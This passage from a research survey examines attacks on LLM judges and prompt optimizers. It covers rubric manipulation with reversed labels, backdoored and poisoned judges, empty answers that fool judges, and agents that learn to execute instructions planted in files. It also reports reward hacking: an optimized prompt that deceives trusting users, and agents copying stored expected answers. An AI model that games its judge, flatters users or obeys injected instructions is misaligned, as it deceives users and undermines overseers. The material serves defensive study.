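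The attack searches for a rubric over several rounds. In each round, it tries candidate rubrics on small samples from both collections and keeps those that do acceptably on the benchmark. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrites them using benchmark pairs that the judge got wrong and target pairs that the judge got right but whose labels the attacker has reversed. The attacker doesn't disclose the reversal, so DeepSeek-V3 treats all of these pairs as mistakes to correct. The attacker finally picks the rubric with the lowest target accuracy among those that do at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark pairs.

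The table gives accuracy on pairs that the search never used. Guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark, original → altered | Target, original | Target, random rewrite | Target, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% | 80.2% | 54.7% |
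| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% | 67.7% | 62.7% |

The largest drop, 27.9 points on SafeRLHF-RMB, left a fairly good judge of harmlessness close to chance, even as its benchmark accuracy rose. The other drops were between 4.6 and 9.5 points, and the attack didn't cause all of that. Rewriting the rubric without any information about its performance accounted for about half of the drop on Ultra-Real and more than half on Ultra-Creative. A developer who is only tidying up a rubric can therefore lose several points on material they didn't check. Wahi had a similar problem with no attacker involved. His judge prompt matched the labels on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

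Reading the altered rubrics might not have revealed the problem. In blind comparisons, both LLM evaluators and people tended to prefer them to the originals. Ding and colleagues conclude that the edits change how much weight each criterion gets without making the rubric confusing or badly written. One of their example rubrics favors shorter answers, and another treats not engaging with a request as the safest response. A reviewer could easily accept either as a reasonable preference.

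The altered rubrics also reduced the accuracy of judges they weren't designed for. On SafeRLHF-RMB, the same rubric lowered Gemma-3-27B's target accuracy from 82.2% to 60.5%. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark cut the drop on Ultra-Real from 9.5 points to 4.3, but left the 27.9-point drop on SafeRLHF-RMB unchanged. A vote among three judges reduced that drop only to 25.7 points.

Ding and colleagues also used the judge's choices to train the weights of small models. They compared a Llama-3-8B model trained under the altered rubric with one trained under the original, using DeepSeek-V3 to pick the better answers. The model trained under the altered rubric lost all eight comparisons, winning between 23.9% and 43.1% of the time. It lost even when training and testing used only benchmark data, where the rubric had passed its check. The check covers a fixed set of pairs, but training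 depends on the judge's choices on a different set.

The examples of damage are fairly mild. One model gave one-word answers when a short explanation would have been better, and another refused harmless requests. An attack on a harmlessness rubric can therefore make a model too cautious, which differs from the effect of the hijacked harm scores described earlier.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues also tested feedback manipulation on a prompt optimizer, giving TextGrad the reversed labels and having it rewrite the rubric, which is itself a prompt. On Anthropic-SafeRLHF, target accuracy fell to 61.3%, slightly lower than with their own search method. But optimizing the rubric for the benchmark without reversed labels had already lowered it to 65.1%. On SafeRLHF-RMB, TextGrad's rubric still scored 79.8%, so the attack's success depended heavily on the search method.

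### Poisoning the judge's training data

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the judge. Their main judge was a version of Mistral-7B trained on 100,000 examples to score answers from 1 to 5. The attacker also controls one of the models being scored and trains it to put the backdoor's trigger in every answer. The judge should then give that model high scores and score other models' answers normally.

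They compared three levels of access:

- With web poisoning, the attacker publishes text that may end up in the training data, but controls neither the scores it receives nor which texts the developer collects. The best option is to put the trigger in good answers that will probably earn top scores anyway.
- A malicious annotator writes both the examples and their scores, but doesn't choose which examples the developer uses.
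- With weight poisoning, the attacker controls all of this and distributes the finished judge, for example through a public model library.

The table shows the average score of the attacker's model before and after poisoning 10% of the judge's training data. The trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a sentence structure.

| Access | Rare word | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
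| Web poisoning | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Malicious annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Weight poisoning | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

Web poisoning helped the attacker with only one of the three triggers. The annotator was much more effective, especially with the style trigger, but 10% of this dataset is 10,000 examples. That is a lot for one dishonest person to contribute, and about five times as many labels as Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt for their general backdoor.

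In the paper's best-known result, poisoning 1% of the data raised the attacker's score from 1.4 to 4.6. The attacker had full control of the judge's training, so this doesn't show that an annotator could do the same with 1,000 examples. An attacker who can distribute a finished judge also has little reason to poison only 1% of the data.

The backdoors were not always well hidden. Before poisoning, the judge gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 42.5% of clean answers. After the annotator's style attack, agreement fell to 23.8%, a drop that a routine check should catch. When the trigger was the rare word, agreement did not fall at any access level.

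Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data for a small guardrail model, a judge that decides whether a prompt is safe. According to the abstract, the poisoned model passed 89% of toxic prompts, but the detailed results put the figure at about 83%. The rate before poisoning was 45%, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%, so a developer who measured only that would not have noticed the attack.

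The most successful remedy was model merging, which averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting model. Tong and colleagues merged a judge that scores single answers with one that compares pairs, and this diluted the backdoor even though both judges were poisoned. Under weight poisoning with the rare word as the trigger, the share of the attacker's answers that got the top score fell from 93.8% to 0%, and the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 53.8%.

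Merging did not help against web poisoning. The attacker's average score stayed about the same (2.33 before merging and 2.38 after), and agreement fell from 55% to 35%. Merging also requires access to the weights, so a developer who rents a judge from a cloud company can't use it. Such a judge would be much harder to poison, though, since web poisoning is probably the only one of the three routes open to an outsider.

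### Honest judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found by accident that an LLM judge could be fooled. They were training a model's weights with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge when the training collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing answers of fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) that only announced a solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

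The judge was given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested ten responses with no useful content, such as isolated punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, all of which a judge should always reject. They used five collections of questions, mostly in math and general reasoning.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
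| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary test of the judge would have missed this. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders was 0.88 and GPT-4o's was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers, which an optimizer might find, more than four times as often as GPT-4o did.

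Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters had the best combination of accuracy and resistance, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were easier to fool. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a great deal on some tasks. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where many answers can't be judged without the question.

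Master-RM-7B is one of two judges that Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained to resist being fooled by empty answers. They added 20,000 responses, each cut off after the first sentence and marked wrong, to 160,000 existing examples. The retrained judge rejected nearly every empty answer, including kinds that were not in the added data, and matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with human graders. But Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same starting model on only the 160,000 existing examples, accepted an average of just 1.1% of empty answers. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a model specifically to check answers, and the extra examples mainly removed the remaining weaknesses.

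### Deliberate attacks and newer judges

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks that add or rewrite text in a poor answer to raise its score. The paper's revised version covers 13 judge models, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B.

The strongest attack combined several manipulations. On translation, it raised the score without a matching gain in quality in 94.6% of cases, but it made the judge prefer the poor answer to the reference in only 51.1% of comparisons. The first measure can overstate the attack's success because it counts even a tiny increase. Judges were easier to fool about summaries than about math, logic or factual knowledge.

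Newer judges were not consistently harder to fool, so a developer shouldn't assume that a better model is a safer judge. Averaged over seven attacks, GPT-5 raised its score without justification in 82.8% of cases and gpt-oss-120B in 92.1%, compared with 71.3% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5's average unearned increase was only about 1.2 points out of 10, which might not matter to someone reading a single score but could matter a lot to an optimizer. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.12, more than the 0.09 that got a genuine improvement through the bicycle shop's gate. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B both came out in August 2025, so the experiments don't measure today's strongest judges.

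The judge's prompt template affected how easily it was fooled as much as the choice of model did. Under one attack, Mistral-7B preferred the poor translation in 37.5% of comparisons with one common template and 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues improved the weaker template by replacing one component at a time and keeping the version that best resisted the attack. Mistral-7B's failure rate, averaged over three attacks, fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. Prompt optimization can therefore also make a judge harder to fool, provided the feedback has not been manipulated.

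Defenses that filter the judge's input stopped many attacks but also made the judge less useful. Breaking up the text before the judge reads it reduced the share of successful attacks to 16.8%, but preserved only 29.7% of the judge's normal performance. Asking another model to look for manipulation left 27.3% of attacks successful and wrongly blocked a third of honest answers. Putting markers around the untrusted answer did not reduce successful attacks, which is another reason for caution about highlighting, the defense that Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues used against fake rewards.

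Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial judges on Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks had little effect. The researchers then rewrote a flawed answer using the judges' scores as guidance and padded it with irrelevant text, which could raise one judge's overall score from about 4 to 8 out of 10. The effect was erratic, and with some amounts of padding the other judge's overall score fell to about 1. The test used a single answer, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

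### Judges of harmfulness

An attacker can use an automatic judge of harm as the hijacked score, and researchers use such judges to measure whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of these judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. The answers came from four open models under five methods of eliciting harmful content.

On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50%. This is less surprising given that the study, to save on labeling, kept only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would mark every remaining answer as harmful and score exactly 50% on a balanced sample. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, and the judges would do better on a normal mixture of answers.

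StrongREJECT had flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but in the filtering step people rated only 1,437 as harmful, so the judge was wrong about 78% of them. These errors affected some attack methods more than others. One method generates many answers and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. It ranked best in one comparison by the judge's count, but worst after correction for false alarms.

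More optimization did not reliably produce more harm. Human ratings stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, and the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, although one of the attacks used a judge's feedback directly. It therefore seems easier to find a judge's mistakes by picking the highest-scoring output from a large number than by gradually steering a model toward them.

These findings are another reason to treat the harm measurements in the hijacked-score experiments with caution, and a good reason to have people label a sample of answers whenever the size of the effect matters.

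### From a bad judge to a bad prompt

None of these studies used a judge with an altered rubric or poisoned weights to score the outputs of a system-prompt optimizer. Ding and colleagues trained weights on the corrupted judge's choices, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues' collapsed run also changed weights. Tong and colleagues used their judges only to score finished answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* optimized attack prompts with uncorrupted judges. Shamsi and colleagues used a judge to guide prompt optimizers, but it scored harm as they had instructed.

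The closest experiment with an uncorrupted judge is in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which trained one model to write system prompts for a second model with fixed weights. For each question, the first model wrote two system prompts, the second model answered under each, and a judge scored both answers from 1 to 10. The difference between the scores guided the first model's training.

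On a standard set of open-ended questions, the average score rose by 0.64 for the smallest of the three answering models, 0.35 for a larger one and 0.16 for the largest. Five existing methods that alter the answer after it is written produced smaller gains. Human evaluators rarely flagged the answers as manipulated. Some of the system prompts were not fluent English. Alazraki and colleagues regard the higher scores as a successful attack on the judge, although some of the increase may reflect better answers.

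This shows that an honest judge's score is enough to shape system prompts. The setup differs somewhat from ordinary prompt optimization because the prompt-writing model's weights changed and it wrote a new prompt for every question. The rest of the argument has to be inferred.

Suppose someone edits the bicycle shop's rubric to favor very short answers. The judge now scores the shorter answers in each batch higher, so the optimizer model proposes the line "Answer in one sentence". The gate rejected this line earlier under the original rubric. With the altered rubric, the gate accepts it, and the line applies to every customer.

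The weakest step is that outputs that exploit the judge have to turn up during optimization. This happens easily when the judge prefers short answers, because length always varies. But ordinary answers about brake pads will probably never contain a rare trigger word. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by training the scored model to produce the trigger every time. A prompt optimizer would need to come across the word by luck, or the attacker would have to plant it in the queries. Empty answers fool many judges and are more likely to turn up than a rare trigger word, but a chatbot rarely gives one unless something pushes it to.

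Even if such an output appears, the optimizer model has to identify what earned the high score and write it as an instruction. Koh and colleagues' optimizer sometimes detected a trigger without ever writing the exact rule. However, models under optimization have found judges' weaknesses without help. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a software-tool simulator that raised its judge's scores by adding assurances of success or repeating the criteria, though its predictions became no more accurate. A prompt optimizer in production also learned to use the words that a judge scored highly.

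The inference is therefore strongest for altered rubrics that reward something ordinary, such as brevity, caution or a confident tone, and weakest for backdoored judges with rare triggers, even though those judges produced some of the most dramatic results.

### Written critiques and bare scores

A judge that writes critiques can make the weak step much easier. If the shop's altered rubric rewards mentions of the extended warranty, a score alone can't point the optimizer toward the warranty until some answer happens to mention it. A judge that writes critiques can complain in the first round that the answer "didn't explain how the customer could protect the purchase". The optimizer model can then propose the warranty line before it has seen any high-scoring example. With Trace's basic step, which has no gate, one such critique might be enough to get the line into the prompt.

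The critique also gives an auditor more to read than a score does. For example, a complaint that a correct answer about opening hours failed to promote a warranty would look odd. An auditor can search a whole run for repeated complaints, which might reveal a pattern that no single critique would.

This helps less if the attacker can find a plausible reason for the change. Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics were plain text, and people tended to prefer them. Critiques in favor of a shorter answer or a more cautious tone would probably pass too, and each might be sensible for its answer. The problem would appear only in their combined effect on the prompt.

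A backdoored judge could also write a fair critique and still give the top score because of a trigger. An optimizer that uses both would receive conflicting signals, while its validation gate would use only the score. Tong and colleagues trained their judges to write feedback as well as scores, but the published measurements cover only the scores.

Making the judge reason before it decides does not reliably help. Wahi found that asking for the rationale before the score improved agreement with the labels in one round of tuning, though most of those labels came from a model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

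Nobody seems to have compared corrupted critiques with corrupted scores in the same prompt optimizer. A useful experiment would give the same goal to an attacker who corrupts critiques and one who corrupts scores, then measure how many rounds each needs and how often a reviewer catches each one.

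## Experiments without an attacker: what honest optimizers learn from flawed scores

A developer who can't tell that a score is false may still see its effects in the optimized prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested this by giving an optimizer flawed rewards and checking whether the resulting prompts described the flaw. Their experiments involved no attacker, but an optimizer that receives only scores can't distinguish a badly designed metric from a hijacked one, so the results are relevant to both.

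### Prompts that describe the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in three settings, each with a reward that they had made exploitable on purpose:

- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favors following the hint if there is one and answering correctly if there isn't.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow AI advice without question, while others check it. The reward favors agreeing with the trusting users.
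- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, such as "rock and roll", and then criticizes its own links. An LLM judge reads the criticism, so admitting that a link is weak can cost points.

One optimized prompt from Targeted Sycophancy contained a complete procedure for deceiving people. The model was to search the notes for signs that the user either consulted professionals or acted on advice as given, then debunk the idea for the first kind of user and confirm it for the second. Anyone who read this prompt would see the problem, even without seeing the scores.

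For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained model weights on the same rewards with reinforcement learning and checked whether those models mentioned the exploit in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described the exploit. In all three settings, the trained models mentioned it less consistently at similar rates of hacking. In Targeted Sycophancy, they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

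An optimized prompt can also contain clues about the metric. The Targeted Sycophancy prompts often recommended sending skeptical users to mental health professionals, and one criterion in the reward was indeed that answers to these users should suggest talking to a human. A developer who distrusts a metric could therefore run an optimizer on it and read the resulting prompt. But the prompt contains only the optimizer model's guess about what the metric rewards, which can be wrong, as it was in the experiments with a hijacked harm score.

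### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. In general, reward hacking became less frequent, the score that GEPA had optimized fell, and the true reward rose. Optimized prompts usually also contain some good advice, which survived the deletion.

In a few cases, though, the remaining text caused some reward hacking. One leftover line was an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and it made the model copy hinted answers more often when the hint looked like a grading script. Examples of the unwanted behavior had a similar effect. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably notice such lines because they look odd.

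They could measure the improvement because they had designed the settings and knew the true reward. A developer with a hijacked metric doesn't know the true reward. The only score available would fall after a successful deletion, so a validation gate that used it would reject the repaired prompt. The developer would need a trusted metric to confirm that the deletion had worked.

### Are prompts easier to monitor than weights?

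Biddulph and Carroll argue that strategies learned through prompt optimization are easier to find and remove than strategies trained into the weights. GEPA doesn't change the weights, so whatever it learns has to be in the prompt, which a developer can read before deployment. A chain of thought appears only when the model is given a task, so a reader may never see the model's reasoning about rare cases. Some models don't write out their reasoning at all, and a model can decide to flatter a user without writing any. A developer can also delete a bad instruction from a prompt, but has no comparable way to remove a single strategy from the weights.

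However, the comparison favored prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose settings where a model could exploit the reward without reasoning about it. They acknowledge that in coding tasks, where cheating takes planning, the chain of thought usually reveals it. The advantage of prompts may therefore be much smaller there.

In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed this gap by showing GEPA some answers from a trained model, but a developer who needs the highest performance may still choose to train the model's weights.

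A more basic objection is that a prompt doesn't have to describe what the model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often wrote no self-criticism even before optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to omit it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the request for criticism before the setting worked as a test. A clean prompt is therefore weak evidence of good behavior if the model had the fault from the start. Wahi adds that people can inspect a prompt and still find it hard to predict the effect of a small change in wording.

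### What happens to rules the metric ignores

A prompt usually contains rules that the metric doesn't score, and an optimizer can rewrite them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested whether such rules survive optimization. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs.

Their most informative task was HotpotQA, where answering a question requires facts from several passages. The initial prompt told the model to reply only with a JSON object (structured text that software can read), cite its sources, keep the answer to 20 words, and decline to answer if the passages didn't contain enough information. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad were scored only on whether answers were correct.

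By the preregistered criterion, all three optimizers broke unscored rules. On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, but citation violations also rose by 10.7 to 41.6 points, after subtracting the violations that optimization fixed.

Han and Kim noticed that violations of the citation, length and abstention rules rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. The optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, but the study capped responses at 200 tokens, so many were cut off before the answer began. The scoring rules counted a response with no JSON object as a violation of every content rule that applied. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from responses cut off this way.

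They then ran the same prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA result | Cap | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net rise in citation violations (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
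| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With a higher token limit, the model cited its sources slightly better than before and declined unanswerable questions about as often, so the optimizers had not made it ignore these rules. The damage at 200 tokens still matters to anyone who deploys a prompt with a tight limit. The bicycle shop's chatbot, for example, puts the customer's next step at the end of each answer, where a tight limit would cut it off first.

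This is fairly good news for safety rules. The rule about declining to answer is the closest to a safety rule, since it tells the model to hold back. It survived optimization even though every question used had an answer, so declining could never earn a point.

The JSON rule did worse. Even at 1,024 tokens, between 25.7% and 62.2% of responses under the optimized prompts began with reasoning, compared with 2.7% under the initial prompt. This is likely because reasoning first made the answers more accurate, so breaking the rule raised the score, but Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately. If this explanation is right, a safety rule is most at risk when following it lowers the score, as refusing a request might under a correctness metric. Their study included no such rule.

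It also could not reliably detect small effects. Han and Kim estimate that, under plausible assumptions, the smallest change they could have detected was about 15 points. For a rule against dangerous advice, even a two-point increase might be unacceptable.

Reading the prompts for missing rules would not have revealed the problem. Each rule's key phrase was still there in 61 of 63 cases, including 27 in which violations had increased. These phrases were found by a text search, which could not detect whether other wording in the prompt weakened or contradicted them.

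Adding the rules to the score worked better but lowered accuracy. When any violation reduced a response's score to zero, the share of GEPA's responses that followed the JSON rule exactly rose from 19.2% to 73.7% at the 200-token cap, while correct answers fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad showed the same pattern with a larger loss of accuracy, and MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt. Han and Kim also tried a filter that rejected any candidate with a net increase in violations. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized candidates, and in three runs the initial prompt itself failed the filter when they evaluated it again.

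### Sincere approval that teaches the wrong rule

Users can also cause harm by approving of work they wanted. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files, sends messages and takes other actions for its user. In the learning phase, the user asks the agent to read a file or message and complete the task described in it, then thanks the agent for doing so. In the test phase, an outsider who had no influence on what the agent learned plants a similar task in new content, but the user asks only for a summary or report. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task anyway.

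The agent learned either by writing skills after each of 12 conversations or by updating its weights through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average attack success rate over five tasks. The researchers repeated the learning phase with the same material in three different orders.

| Model and method | Before learning | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, skills | 1.3% | 19.2% | 39.0% | 68.0% |
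| GPT-OSS-120B, skills | 4.7% | 53.5% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, skills | 11.0% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| Inkling-Small, skills | 2.2% | 16.2% | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, weights | 1.2% | 18.5% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, weights | 7.2% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Inkling-Small, weights | 3.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The average rose in all 21 cases, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is much less predictable. The paper's headline figures come from the first order, where GPT-OSS-120B did far worse than in the other two.

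The user always asked during the learning phase, so their approval was consistent with both "do what the file says" and "do what the file says if the user asks". The optimizer with a hijacked harm score had a similar problem, because it never received a harmless query that could have ruled out its explanation.

Further experiments with Qwen3.8-27B support this account. On one task, approval raised the attack success rate from 0% to 35.8%. Adding 12 conversations in which the user praised the agent for reading ordinary files that contained no task left the rate almost unchanged, at 35.0%. When the files contained a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. Additional honest feedback therefore helped only when it included cases where the two rules led to different actions.

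A developer who measured only the requested work could have mistaken the result for an improvement. On one task, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of delivering the summary rose from 44.2% to 97.5% after it learned skills, but it also added someone to a chat channel without permission in 62.5% of the test conversations.

### Skills that look harmless

In the set of learned skills behind GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% attack success rate on one task, seven of the 17 skills in use included a rule that the agent should carry out instructions it found in files. None required the user's permission. Like the planted backdoor rules in SkillOpt's skill files, these rules were in plain English, and a reviewer could have deleted them.

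Other skills would have been much easier to miss. On the same task, Qwen3.8-27B used six skills about the format and tone of replies, and a reviewer who read only their names and descriptions would have seen nothing unusual. None told the agent to follow instructions in a file, but all six included an example in which the agent had created the file requested in the text. With these skills, the model carried out 45.0% of the planted tasks.

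Mentioning permission in the skills was not enough either. Wang, Liu and colleagues built seven skills that told the agent to carry out embedded tasks and tested them on harmful instructions, such as deleting files. The system selected four of the skills for the test request. Three of the four were written to apply when the user asked the agent to handle requests in the text, but their step-by-step procedures did not include checking whether the user had asked. The agent carried out the harmful instruction in 119 of 162 conversations (73%), compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. The researchers had picked these instructions in an initial screening, so the 73% rate is not an estimate for harmful instructions in general.

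Four of the 60 sets of skills from the main experiment did include a rule to ask the user first. Agents with these sets carried out none of the planted tasks and still completed at least 94.4% of the authorized ones. A reviewer who knew about this problem could therefore have checked for that one rule. In a separate test, marking where outside text began and ended and adding an instruction not to obey it without permission was less effective, cutting the attack success rate from 97.5% to 47.5%.

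### Reading the history of a run

A reviewer might be able to trace a bad instruction to its source through the successive versions of a prompt, but GEPA's history mostly shows which edit raised the score, not which problem the edit was supposed to solve. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the edits looked sensible but missed the real fault.

One experiment started from GEPA's official prompt for school math problems, which made the model write its final answer before its working, so the reasoning could not help. With a small Qwen model suggesting the edits, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The optimizer kept adding advice about working step by step and checking calculations, but never identified the order of the two fields as the problem. Swapping them by hand raised accuracy to 85.59%.

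The faulty instruction was visible throughout. Someone reading the history would have seen a series of reasonable edits to fix poor arithmetic, and might well have accepted that arithmetic was the problem. The result also fits Han and Kim's, since accuracy in both studies seems to have depended on whether the model could reason before answering.

Liu, Xia and colleagues propose an optimizer called VISTA, which labels each edit with the suspected cause of the failures and records how much accuracy changed. It reached 87.57% accuracy from the same starting prompt. The labels make a run easier to follow, but most of the improvement came from a handwritten list of common faults that VISTA used to generate its suggestions. Without the list, accuracy was only 22.97%.

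The labels also might not reveal that an attacker had manipulated the score, because VISTA picks the explanation whose edit raises the score most. If an attacker rewarded answers that mentioned the bicycle shop's warranty, VISTA might record the new prompt line as a fix for incomplete answers, with a measured gain to support that label.

### When reading the prompt is enough

A bare score is hard to audit, but the prompt that results from it is often easy to read, which helps a developer who can't inspect the metric. Reading the prompt helps most when the exploit is so unusual that the optimizer has to spell it out. For example, a model is unlikely to sort users by how trusting they are unless told to, so that instruction has to appear somewhere in the prompt.

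Reading the prompt is much less useful when the instruction is something a careful developer might have written. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimizer that rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with a rigid preamble full of terms the judge scored highly. The preamble added nothing, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for a house style. To catch this, the developer would have to remove the instruction and measure the effect with a metric that doesn't share the judge's bias.

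Long prompts make the job harder, though perhaps less than one might expect. *ESPO* (2026), which introduces a competing optimizer, reports that GEPA's HotpotQA prompt grew to 2,845 characters, or about a page, while its own reached similar accuracy with 1,008. Han and Kim cite a study with worse cases, in which optimized prompts were up to 14.7 times as long as the originals. Biddulph and Carroll's method of removing instructions that don't affect the reward could help, but with a hijacked score it would keep exactly the instructions that the attacker had rewarded. It would therefore be useful for finding those instructions, but using it as an automatic cleanup would be dangerous.

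The larger problem may be that nobody reads the text. A company that optimizes one prompt a month can easily assign someone to read it. A personal agent that rewrites its skills after every conversation has no obvious reviewer except its user, who may not know that the skills exist. In the OpenClaw experiments, 12 conversations could produce about 30 skills.

There is also little evidence about how well reviewers find problems in prompts. Biddulph and Carroll knew which exploit to look for when they checked whether a prompt described it. Finding an unknown problem is harder, and none of these studies measured how often reviewers succeed at it.

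### What changes when somebody wants to hide

When the developer is honest, nobody is trying to disguise what the optimizer learns. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless somebody trains the optimizer model to write that way. They note that other methods can find random-looking strings that control a model's behavior. An attacker who controls only the score doesn't choose the wording, which limits how much they can hide. The prompts from the hijacked harm score were also readable, but that attack wasn't designed to keep them innocuous.

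A more careful attacker could choose a goal that sounds reasonable in writing, such as shorter answers or more caution. They could also rehearse on their own copy of the system and use only the manipulation that produced the most innocent text. If 80% of exploits lead to a prompt that describes them plainly, and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries ten different exploits has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. The average over exploits that researchers picked for other reasons is therefore a poor guide to the exploit such an attacker would use.

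An attack is also harder to prove because honest feedback can produce the same flaws as poisoned feedback. For example, a skill that tells an agent to carry out every instruction in a file could come from poisoned feedback or from a dozen polite thank-yous. A reviewer can delete the skill in either case, but would have to examine the feedback to find out whether somebody planted it.

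## Reports from deployed systems

The attacks described so far all took place in experiments. There are fewer reports from deployed systems, and the most detailed one covers accidents rather than attacks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes several months of automated prompt optimization in production during 2026. He used ten small sets of test cases, with 9 to 100 cases each. Nine sets were for reviewing contracts and other commercial documents, and one was for rating code quality.

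### Four kinds of failure

Wahi counts eleven ways in which the scores went wrong, although the paper labels twelve. He sorts them into four groups:

- Biased judges. One LLM judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it never released the memory it used, and a human expert gave it 1. Another judge failed an agent for overlooking a stray semicolon, when the agent had correctly reported an illegal 36-month term in the same clause.
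- Faults in the software around the judge. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. That happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, and the gate accepted the empty rubric.
- Wrong reference answers. A software bug reversed some labels, and one badly written test case required the agent to report a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation.
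- Reward hacking. Some agents found stored copies of the expected answers and repeated them. In another case, the optimizer learned to imitate the judge's vocabulary.

### Deleted tax rules and borrowed vocabulary

Human reviewers decided whether each contract clause broke the rules, but the program that turned their decisions into labels reversed some of them. It looked for a particular piece of text in each record's metadata and marked the clause as compliant if the text was missing, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation.

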